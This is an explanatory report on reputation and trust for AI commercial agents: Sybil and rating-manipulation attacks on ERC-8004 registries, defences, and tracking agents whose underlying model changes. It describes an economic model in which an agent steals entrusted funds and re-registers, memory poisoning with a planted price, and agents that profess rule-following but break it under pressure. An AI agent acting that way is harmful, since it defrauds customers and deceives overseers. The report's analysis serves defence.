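If C had created 1,000 identities instead of one, their combined share would still be 0.58, because that share depends on how much trust A and B give them. EigenTrust therefore limits the benefit of additional identities, but agents can still raise their scores by praising each other. It also assumes that agents who serve others well report honestly about third parties, though a competitor may have good reason not to.

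### Cheap identities and the attacks they allow

Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Requiring each identity to solve a computing puzzle is not enough to prevent this. If every identity must solve its puzzle at the same moment, a party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants. If the tests happen at different times, one computer can pass as any number. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because enough fake identities can vouch for more.

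When new identities are easy to create, a cheat can also escape a bad record by taking a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a community whose members meet repeatedly and can change their names for free. Since any newcomer may be a returning cheat, members treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have behaved well for a period. Friedman and Resnick showed that no stable arrangement does much better while new names are free.

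A buyer can look for signs of these attacks, although each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Attack | Sign in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities praise a supplier | Many new accounts with similar wording, timing or funding | One company runs many purchasing agents |
| A group of real agents praise one another | High ratings inside the group and few from outside | A specialised trade with few firms |
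| A rival files false complaints | A sudden burst of complaints from accounts with no known orders | A faulty batch of goods |
| A supplier discards a bad name | A new name appears as an old one disappears, with the same products or bank account | Somebody has bought the business |
| A supplier behaves well on small deals, then cheats on a large one | Many small successes, followed by much larger orders | The business is growing |

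False complaints can do as much damage as false praise. A supplier with 48 successes and 2 failures has a beta estimate of 0.942, and 50 invented complaints would reduce it to 0.480. The small-deals attack is the hardest to detect in advance because every report before the theft is true.

### When an agent gains by abandoning its name

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses in each period whether to serve its customers honestly for a fee or to take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. A better reputation and a longer record each bring the agent more business.

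The simplest version assumes that reputations change very slowly and that the agent has paid no deposit. Let v be the money customers entrust to the agent in each period, f the share it earns as a fee, and θ the share it could steal. Let β be the present value of a dollar earned one period later, and κ the cost of starting again. Honest service for ever is worth f·v / (1 − β). If the new identity's small income is left out, cheating pays when

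θ·v − κ > f·v / (1 − β).

Gatta and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.06 for f, 0.7 for θ and 0.9 for β. With these values, an agent entrusted with $20,000 per period could earn the equivalent of $12,000 by staying honest or steal $14,000 at once, so it gains by cheating if starting again costs less than $2,000. If it were entrusted with only $2,000, it would gain $200 by cheating, before the cost of starting again. A restart cost of $1,000 would therefore deter the agent while it is entrusted with $2,000, but not after a good reputation has raised that to $20,000.

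This happens whenever θ is greater than f / (1 − β), because each additional dollar of business then adds more to the amount the agent could steal than to the value of staying honest. For a more patient agent with a β of 0.95, the honest income is worth $24,000, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can also make honesty more profitable than stealing. With a deposit of 20% of the money entrusted, the agent would gain only $10,000 by stealing, while honest service would be worth $10,800 if locking up the deposit costs the agent 3% per period. However, larger deposits also lead honest agents in the model to spend less on quality. If locking up money costs more than 1 − β per period, a larger deposit can even make cheating more tempting for an agent that handles a lot of business.

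The model also gives registries a reason not to let a cheat keep most of its old record. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, forcing the agent to start over from almost nothing generally left fewer situations in which it gained by cheating.

The model uses assumed values rather than market measurements, so its results show how the incentives work but don't predict how many agents will cheat. It also assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. If customers miss some frauds or don't report them, cheating is more attractive than the formula implies.

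### What the ERC-8004 ratings contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ERC-8004 reputation registries, the largest public collection of such ratings. Almost any blockchain account can write to these registries. The researchers collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
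|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the data | 29 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 | 3 February 2026 |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 95.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
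| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The third row probably overstates the number of working agents. Xiong and colleagues call the services live in their summary, but their classification requires only that the agent's description lists a service. The figures on evidence cover only ratings whose linked file the researchers could read. A second calculation in the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row.

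A rating with no evidence attached may still come from a real customer. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402, a payment protocol for agents, produces. About 94% of reviewers had not, and those reviewers wrote 95% of the ratings. They could still have paid by other means or from another account.

Manipulation is cheap partly because a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

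(n + 1)·τ − n·m

moves the average to any target τ. Ten ratings that average 60 become an average of 90 with a single rating of 390. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 and using the median would stop this trick, but not an attacker with many accounts. About 1,553 ratings of zero would lower the same agent's median, at a cost of roughly $4.20 on Base. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and tells users to choose which reviewers to count. That requires systems for rating reviewers, which according to Xiong and colleagues do not exist yet.

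The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers use the field for a score out of 5, others for a score out of 100, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings that share the label "review" mix scores out of 5 and out of 100. A buyer who averages them gets a number with no clear meaning, even if every reviewer is honest.

The flagged ratings would mislead buyers most on Ethereum. Among rated agents there with a valid description and a service, 81% had at least one flagged rating. For those that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On Base, the flagged reviewers rated nearly every agent, including thousands with no description, which looks more like automated activity than an attempt to sell a particular service.

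### How flagging by shared funding can err

A new blockchain account usually needs a little of the chain's currency to pay for its first transaction. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, but report no error rate for this method.

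The method can flag honest customers. If two strangers withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange may be the first funder of both their wallets. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. A company that funds its staff's wallets, or a platform that funds its users' wallets, would create the same pattern.

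The ratings with proof of payment suggest that this matters. Reviewers on Base declared such proof for 770 ratings, and the method flagged 92.6% of these, the same proportion as among ratings without evidence. Yet 668 of the 770 cite a real payment into one escrow contract, which holds the money until a job is complete. At least 611 flagged ratings must therefore cite a real payment. The published figures don't show whether the reviewers paid themselves, cited other people's payments, or were genuine customers whose platform funded their wallets.

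The method can also miss attackers, for example if they fund each account from a different source. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. The funding rule excluded smart contracts, so the researchers found this group by separately analysing funding from smart contracts and the accounts' behaviour.

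Reviewers' behaviour is often stronger evidence of fabrication than shared funding alone. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in one day, an average of one every 14 seconds. Nearly three quarters of the scores were exactly 70. The common funder might be an exchange, but that is unlikely to explain the pace or the repeated scores.

A buyer who finds shared funding should investigate before discounting the reports, because wrongly flagging them can also do harm. If the 50 positive reports in the earlier example came from 50 real customers, counting them as one report would lower a good supplier's estimate from 0.927 to 0.333.

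### How well the defences work

**Proof of payment.** A registry could accept a rating only if the reviewer has paid the agent. It would have to check that the payment came from the reviewer, went to the agent and happened before the rating. Asking only for a payment reference achieves little, because anyone can copy one from the blockchain.

Xiong and colleagues suggest checking for a payment to the agent's registered wallet. This rule would reject ratings of jobs that customers paid for through escrow, because the money goes to the escrow contract and then to a different address. Several agents may also share one wallet, in which case the payment doesn't show which one did the work. A workable check would need a signed receipt that names the job, the customer and the agent.

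Even a valid receipt may come from a supplier that bought from itself. The money returns to the supplier, so the attack costs only the fees. With a 1% fee, 50 fake purchases of $200 would cost $100, while 50 ratings without proof of purchase would cost about 14 cents on Base. The $100 would discourage somebody who wants to sell $5 reports, but not somebody who hopes to steal $20,000.

If every reviewer must present a credential that names a verified company or person as its principal, the buyer can count 50 accounts with the same principal as one reviewer. This is the most direct defence against Sybil identities, and it relies on the kind of certifying authority that Douceur considered necessary. It also makes it harder for a supplier to escape a bad reputation by creating new agents, because they would have the same principal.

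The count of principals is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. If a criminal can register a company for $100, 50 separate principals cost $5,000, which is a real but surmountable obstacle. Binding also doesn't stop several real companies from agreeing to praise one another.

**Limits on trust flow.** *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the money at risk instead of trying to identify false reports. Each link between two agents has a capacity, which is the amount of money one trusts the other with. A payment can go ahead only if the links from the buyer to the supplier have enough free capacity for the whole amount. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the order.

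Suppose only two links, each with a capacity of 10, connect honest agents to a criminal's identities. Every payment from an honest agent to the criminal has to use one of these links, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time. The criminal can't raise this limit by creating 10,000 identities and giving the links between them capacities of 1,000 each.

If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved capacity is released and the buyer's direct link to the supplier grows by the price of the order. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity is permanently lost. False complaints therefore destroy capacity, but only a limited amount. When paths can have at most four links, a malicious buyer who pays $100 to honest sellers can destroy at most $300 of capacity between honest agents.

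In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, as the mathematics guarantees. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at current Ethereum prices, which would be a small addition to a hardware order but 4 to 21 times the price of a one-cent request.

However, the limit grows when a dishonest supplier behaves well. After one satisfactory order of $200, a buyer's direct link to the supplier has a capacity of $200. If each later order uses the whole capacity, the capacity doubles every time and passes $20,000 after the eighth order. Requiring the supplier to deliver $25,600 of satisfactory goods first is a much better safeguard than requiring 50 free ratings, but the supplier can make a normal profit on those goods and then steal $20,000.

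The guarantee also holds only if buyers report problems before the deadline. If a buyer doesn't, the system frees the capacity as though nothing had gone wrong. If servers fail a week after the deadline, the same capacity may already be supporting another bad order. Finally, the initial trust comes from a set of agents that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest, so someone still has to choose those agents.

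**Recomputable scores.** A score is recomputable if its publisher releases the signed reports behind it, the exact formula and a list of any reports it left out. The buyer can then check the arithmetic and try its own rules. For the supplier with 53 reports, the buyer could calculate 0.927 from all of them, 0.333 with one report per principal, and 0.2 without the suspicious ones. The large difference between these results means that the score depends mostly on whether the 50 accounts behind the suspicious reports are independent.

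This prevents the publisher from quietly improving a paying customer's score, if the buyer can also detect missing reports, for example with an append-only log. The reports can still be false. Xiong and colleagues could recalculate the ERC-8004 scores without the flagged reviewers because the ratings were public, but a buyer who sees only "4.8 out of 5" on a private platform can't do the same.

A buyer that can recompute scores can count reports by principal, and requiring proof of payment makes each principal's report more expensive to fake. Limiting trust flow reduces the loss when both of these defences fail.

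### The costs to privacy and to honest newcomers

Most of these defences require customers to reveal more about themselves. A public rating with a receipt can show competitors which supplier a company uses, what it pays and when it buys. In AgentValve, anyone can reconstruct the whole trust network from public blockchain data. Binding reviewers to named principals may also discourage complaints, especially from a small firm that depends on the supplier it wants to criticise.

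Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted issuer gives each person only one pseudonym for a particular community. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the pseudonym without seeing it. Other members then know that two pseudonyms belong to two different people, but neither they nor the issuer can link a pseudonym to a name. For agents, this could let a buyer count independent principals without learning who they are.

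The pseudonym must be hard to replace, but this creates problems. An honest company whose secret key leaks would need a new pseudonym, and a careless issuer might also give one to a cheat who falsely claims a leak. A supplier that made mistakes in its first month would keep that record for years, unless the community gives old reports less weight.

Newcomers can also face fees and slow growth. In AgentValve, a new supplier can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of order capacity, so a $200 fee allows $200 of orders at a time. The fee prevents a criminal from getting free capacity with each new name, but honest suppliers pay it too. An honest supplier can then reach a $20,000 order from one buyer after eight successful orders that double in size, if the buyer needs that many, but a buyer of office hardware may place only one order a year.

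Verified credentials can reduce this cost for an established company with a new agent, because the company already has a record and something to lose, but they help a new company much less. A marketplace that wants new suppliers could pay their entry fees after checking their identities, but it would have to prevent anyone from collecting the subsidy repeatedly under different names.

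## Keeping behavioural evidence current when agents change

If a supplier has replaced the model behind its agent, even 200 genuine reports about the old model may be a poor guide to the next order. The purchasing agent may also be least careful at this point. Chen found that the more capable models check a partner much less once it has been right many times.

### What can change behind the same name

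The model is only one of several things that can change while an agent keeps its name, key and address.

| What changes | Example | What the buyer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier moves to a newer or cheaper model | A new version number on the Agent Card, if the supplier updates it |
| Settings | The model does less reasoning before it answers | Faster replies, at most |
| Instructions | The system prompt allows larger discounts | Nothing directly |
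| Tools and harness | The agent no longer pauses for a person's approval | New skills on the card, if the supplier lists them |
| Memory | A customer plants a false price in the agent's notes | Nothing |
| Serving software | A bug at the model's provider garbles some replies | Odd replies |
| Operator | The supplier sells the agent to another company | A new principal on the credential, or a transfer on a blockchain |
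| Control by an attacker | A thief uses the agent's key | Nothing until the agent's conduct changes |

The buyer mostly depends on the supplier to announce these changes, and the supplier may not know about them either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's replies worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A sales agent that used that model would have become worse without the supplier changing it. Also in 2025, rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok on X in three incidents.

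Changing an agent's settings can matter as much as changing its version. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared coding agents that used the same model and harness at different levels of reasoning effort. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest level increased its number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4. More actions may mean more careful work or more chances to go wrong, so a record of behaviour at one setting may not apply to the other.

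An agent's memory changes with every conversation it stores. Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to lose track of a task as the text they process gets longer, so an agent's behaviour can change even during a single negotiation.

### How much behaviour shifts between versions

Concern about unannounced changes to models goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved quite differently from one version to the next. Later studies have looked more closely at which cases get worse after an update.

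*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families, plus the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. An update could raise average accuracy while making the model fail questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Suppose the old model handles 90 of 100 test orders correctly and the new one handles 95. The new model may have fixed nine old failures and broken four orders that used to work, which would make the agent worse for a buyer whose orders resemble those four.

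No single signal best predicted which cases would break across all tasks. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new versions' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code. So a buyer can't find all the broken cases by rechecking only the orders on which the new agent seems unsure.

The direction of the change matters too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and found that going back to an older version could break many more cases than the upgrade had. Suppliers have a reason to go back because older models get cheaper when new ones come out.

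Model versions can also differ in output errors that don't involve judgement. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote code in the wrong programming language and another wrapped its output in extra data. A person could work around either error, but the extra data could stop an ordering program that expects a fixed format. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4, given the same prompt on consecutive days, wrote a database function that passed every test on the first day and one that failed a test on the second. It suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. This is weak evidence of such a change, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing has changed.

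A buyer comparing versions of an agent should look at what each version does and ignore differences in wording. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that even when an agent behaved consistently across runs, its text matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Its sequence of tool calls was more informative, since runs that departed from a reference sequence were nearly three times as likely to fail.

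### Moving an agent's persona and memories to a new model

Operators often assume that an agent stays the same if they load its old files onto a new model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by dividing an agent into its model, stored files and task instructions, then replacing only the model.

The files described a compliance-minded office assistant and gave it three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Three open-weight models received identical files: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers then presented 96 multiple-choice problems from 12 regulated fields, most of which put the agent under pressure to break a rule, for example from an impatient manager. Each run had three steps:

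1. Ask the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. Present the problem and record its choice.
3. Challenge the choice and record whether the agent changes it.

A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers. To measure how much the results varied by chance, the researchers also ran every agent a second time in a fresh session with nothing changed. Five repeats of each problem, across three models and four versions of the stored files and sessions, made 5,760 runs.

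| Model | Followed the rule after the challenge | Difference when rerun unchanged | Effect of the persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 93.8% | 0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Gemma | 97.1% | 0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | 0.2 points | +1.2 points |

Replacing GLM with Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), and replacing DeepSeek with Gemma changed it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

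The stored files helped only Gemma significantly. Without them, Gemma followed the rule 91.2% of the time and would have ranked below GLM instead of above it. A note saying that the infrastructure had changed and that the agent should keep to its principles made no significant difference to any model.

The agents' stated intentions did not predict whether they would follow the rules. All three models expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs where they later broke them. A new model's assurance that it will honour the old model's commitments therefore gives a buyer no evidence that it will.

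Kang and colleagues conclude that whether an agent's conduct survives a change of model depends on which two models are involved. The number of runs makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The problems came from only 12 scenarios, and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, so the 2.5-point difference may well be due to chance. The results for GLM and DeepSeek are also compatible with a true difference of up to 3.5 points, as large as the one between GLM and Gemma. Two models with equal averages may also fail on different problems.

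Even if this difference is real, a buyer would find it very hard to notice, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 97.1% and 93.8% requires about 620 independent trials with each model.

### Giving recent orders more weight

Since a buyer often can't tell when an agent has changed, it can reduce the weight of every old observation as new ones arrive. Jøsang and Ismail included this in their beta reputation system. They chose a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, and multiplied all earlier evidence by λ each time a new report came in:

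new successes = λ × old successes + latest success,

and likewise for failures. The latest order has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. A factor of 1 forgets nothing, while a factor of 0 keeps only the latest order. The buyer needs to store only two running totals.

The total weight W of a very long record is

W = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by λ gives the same series without its first term, so W − λW = 1 and

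W = 1 / (1 − λ).

Even after thousands of orders, a buyer never has more than 10 orders' worth of evidence with λ = 0.9, or 100 with λ = 0.99. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between adaptability and certainty.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out that strong certainty can therefore be impossible. They say in passing that a factor of 0.9 is worth at most eight observations, but their own proof gives ten. The limit has practical consequences for the evidence needed to support a claim about reliability:

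| Forgetting factor | Maximum weight | Highest possible beta estimate | Failure rate that a perfect record can rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 orders | 0.917 | Above 24% |
| 0.99 | 100 orders | 0.990 | Above 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 orders | 0.999 | Above 0.3% |

A claim that fewer than 1% of orders fail needs 299 orders without a failure, so no record can support it under a factor of 0.99. Under a factor of 0.999, a perfect record can support it after 356 orders, but such a long memory is slow to reflect changes in the agent. Under a factor of 0.9, an agent could never reach a promotion threshold such as SAFEFLOW's 0.98.

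A low factor also makes the estimate change more with each new outcome. In an example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, an agent succeeds five times and then fails once. The failure lowers the ordinary beta estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the estimate falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so one failure roughly cancels five successes.

There is no generally accepted way to choose the factor. One suggestion from earlier work is 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the agent's behaviour stays the same. If a buyer orders once a month and the supplier changes its model every quarter, m is 3 and the factor is 0.67. The buyer would never have more than three orders' worth of evidence. This limit reflects the buyer's actual position, since only about three orders come from the same model.

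The best test among language models gives little help with the choice. Sarker and colleagues recalculated the scores from their negotiation experiment with four factors and counted how often honest agents identified the saboteur:

| Factor | Identified the saboteur | Blamed an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 2.0% |

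A forgetting factor of 0.9 did best, but only 1.2 points better than no forgetting. These results were recalculated from recorded negotiations in which the agents had seen scores based on 0.9. The experiment also had a fixed saboteur, so it did not test how well a forgetting factor handles a sudden change in behaviour, which is its purpose.

Discounting by the number of orders has no effect while an agent is idle, so a supplier that made its last delivery two years ago keeps its full score. Cairn, the system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), discounts by elapsed time instead, halving a rating's weight every three days. After 30 days without new ratings, 200 successes count as much as 0.2 new ones, and the reliability estimate has fallen from 0.995 to 0.54. This half-life may suit agents that handle hundreds of requests a day, but the rating from a monthly hardware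 order would lose 99.9% of its weight before the next order.

### A new model after 200 successful orders

Suppose the supplier's agent has filled 200 orders without a failure. The supplier then replaces the model, and the true success rate drops to 60%. Of the next 20 orders, 12 go well. The plain beta estimate is

(212 + 1) / (220 + 2) = 0.959,

so the buyer would still regard the agent as excellent.

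With a factor of 0.9, the 200 old successes have a combined weight of about 1.2 by this time, and the 20 new orders have about 8.8. If the failures are evenly spread, the new orders contribute about 5.3 successes and 3.5 failures. The estimate is then (1.2 + 5.3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.62.

The estimate depends heavily on the order of events. It would be 0.78 if all eight failures came first and 0.44 if they all came last. The first pattern might mean the supplier has fixed a fault, but it could equally be luck.

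If the buyer knows about the new model, it can restart the count and use only the 20 new orders. This gives an estimate of (12 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 0.591. With so few orders, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, but the estimate no longer depends on the old model.

The buyer could also keep part of the old record, for example a tenth of it. The 200 successes then count as 20, and the estimate is (20 + 12 + 1) / (20 + 20 + 2), or 0.786. The next table compares these methods and shows how much each disadvantages the supplier if the new model is as good as the old one.

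| Method | Estimate after 12 successes in 20 | Orders until the estimate falls below 0.8 | Estimate if all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything equally | 0.959 | 198 | 0.995 |
| Factor of 0.99 | 0.909 | 60 | 0.989 |
| Keep a tenth at the change | 0.786 | 18 | 0.976 |
| Factor of 0.9 | 0.624 | 5 | 0.917 |
| Restart at the change | 0.591 | 0 | 0.955 |

A restart is better than a factor of 0.9 in both situations. It gets closer to the true rate when the model is worse, and it gives a good model more credit after 20 clean orders. But the buyer has to know when the change happened, which a forgetting factor doesn't require. A buyer can combine the two by restarting at each announced change and using a mild factor, such as 0.99, to account for unannounced ones.

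*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict form of restart for a company's own agents. When the provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the affected agent, discards the baseline used to monitor it, and restores it only after new tests. Nobody may waive this process for agents in the two highest risk tiers. A buyer can't suspend a supplier's agent, but it can stop sending that agent large orders.

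Keeping part of the old evidence makes sense when much of the agent's behaviour is likely to carry over. *Deliberative Curation* shrinks both parameters of the beta distribution by the same proportion while an agent is inactive. This preserves the score but leaves less evidence behind it, so new results change the score faster. A buyer that looks only at the score would not see that the evidence has shrunk, because an agent with 200 old successes would still show 0.995 after a year without work. How much to keep after a model change is a matter of judgement. A supplier whose last four upgrades made no noticeable difference deserves to keep a larger proportion than a supplier with no such history.

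### Detecting a change that nobody announced

The buyer can restart at an undeclared change only if it detects the change. The simplest method is to keep asking questions whose answers the buyer already knows, which Mittal recommends asking before a first purchase. For example, the purchasing agent might request ten quotes a week for products with fixed list prices.

Suppose the old model gets 98% of these right, and the buyer investigates whenever three or more of the ten are wrong. An unchanged agent would set off a false alarm in 0.09% of weeks, or about once in 22 years. If accuracy falls to 60%, the buyer has an 83% chance of catching the decline in the first week. If it falls only to 93%, the chance is 2.8% a week, and catching the decline takes about 35 weeks on average. A lower threshold would catch the smaller decline sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

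Repeating a set of questions measures something the buyer cares about, but only for the tasks in that set. Statistical methods test for any change in the model's output, whether or not it matters to the buyer.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap method of this kind. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. At the lowest randomness setting, it picks the token with the highest score, so it normally gives the same answer each time. But some prompts lead to a near-tie between two tokens, and the answer can then vary because of tiny rounding differences. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model then gives only one of the two answers.

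The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Ask each of the five 50 times to establish how often each answer appears.
3. At each later check, ask each of them three times and compare the answers with the earlier frequencies.

Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence about whether a model has changed. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

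The researchers tested this on nine open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. The method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that also used only the model's answers cost $67 a year and did this 88% of the time.

They also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, which occurred on January 29, when the company started sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for the live services, because the true history of most of them is unknown. Confirming a change took at least four days, because the researchers counted it only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for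 at least four more.

A dishonest provider may replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor corrects for this shift, then counts the replies that still score above 3. A count that is too high suggests that another model wrote some of the replies.

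On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit of 200 replies. At that rate, a buyer auditing weekly would get three or four false alarms a year. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and request type. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 replies. That substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. A provider trying to save money could easily choose such a substitute.

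Neither statistical method suits the hardware buyer well. The purchasing agent reaches the model through the supplier's agent, which adds its own instructions and stock data, and the buyer can't set the model's randomness. *API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the advertised model, so it can't check a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The supplier could more easily use these methods on its own provider. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises operators to fix the exact model version where they can, log it with every decision, and rerun a set of recorded cases at every update. The buyer could ask the supplier for the results.

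A detected change is a reason to check the next few orders more closely. It is not evidence that the agent's performance has declined, because a repair or an improvement would also set off the alarm.

### Attesting the agent again

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends re-attestation, which means producing new signed evidence about what is running, when an agent or its model changes. It recommends that model developers provide verifiable information about a model's origin and abilities, and signal material changes such as fine-tuning (further training) or a capability upgrade. The companies that deploy agents should then have them re-attested and manage their credentials accordingly.

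In the hardware purchase, this could work as follows:

1. The model's developer announces a new version.
2. The supplier tests its sales agent with that version and decides to adopt it.
3. The issuer revokes the credential for the old configuration and signs one for the new configuration.
4. At the next contact, the purchasing agent notices that the configuration differs from the one in its records.
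5. It starts a new count for the new configuration and returns to small orders until it has enough evidence.

Without the fifth step, the buyer would have a current credential and an outdated estimate.

The advice doesn't specify which changes are material. Requiring a new attestation after every change to an agent's memory would be unworkable, since memory can change with each message. A reasonable rule would require one when the model, system prompt, tools or operator changes, and check memory during the transaction. The whole chain also depends on the first announcement. If a provider redirects requests to another model and mentions it only in a changelog, the supplier may keep presenting a credential that is no longer accurate.

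*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes checking agents at the moment of contact. An agent must present its credentials and answer a challenge about its current state, such as its context or workload. In tests on an Ethereum test network, the whole procedure took seconds and cost less than a dollar. The challenge could help a buyer avoid an agent that is overloaded or has lost the details of a negotiation. But an agent can pass the check and still make worse decisions than it did last month.

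### Whether a record should follow an agent

The buyer can keep separate records for the principal (the supplier) and its software, because late deliveries depend on the supplier's warehouse and misread requests depend mostly on the software. When something changes, the buyer can then decide what to do with each record. Restarting the entire record every time would discard useful evidence.

| Event | Record of the principal (honesty, delivery, refunds) | Record of the software (misread requests, wrong quotes) |
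|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Keep | Restart, or keep a part |
| Copy run by the same company | Keep, and share it among the copies | Keep while the configurations match |
| Copy run by another company | Use the new company's own record | Keep while the configurations match |
| Sale to another company | Use the new owner's own record | Keep if the new owner changes nothing |
| Takeover by an attacker | Suspend until the company regains control | Suspend, and leave out orders from the takeover |

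The sale of a business is the most dangerous event in the table, because a good record may be worth most to a buyer who plans to use it for one large fraud. An honest buyer loses less than a fraudulent one if the principal's record doesn't transfer automatically, because it can show its own record and its contracts with the old staff and warehouse.

If an agent has earned permission to receive orders of up to $20,000 and its operator starts 100 copies with the same limit, the buyer could have $2 million at risk based on one agent's record. The buyer should apply the limit to all the copies together.

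Upgrades raise the opposite problem from sales, since a supplier may want to lose its record. If announcing a "version 2" restarts the count, the estimate for an agent that has failed on all of its first three orders rises from 1/5, or 0.2, to 0.5. The supplier could do this after every few complaints, and it would be easier than discarding the whole identity because the company keeps its name, domain and credentials. A supplier with 200 successes would instead have a reason to hide an upgrade, because admitting to it would lower its estimate from 0.995 to 0.5.

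The buyer can remove most of the first incentive by using the lower of the old and new estimates until the new version has completed, say, 20 orders. To reduce the second, it can keep part of a good record when the supplier announces an upgrade in advance, and restart the record from scratch when it discovers an upgrade that the supplier concealed. A supplier that has fixed a fault shouldn't have to wait for 20 orders, though. It could rerun the requests that the old version got wrong, along with similar ones that the buyer chooses and the supplier hasn't seen.

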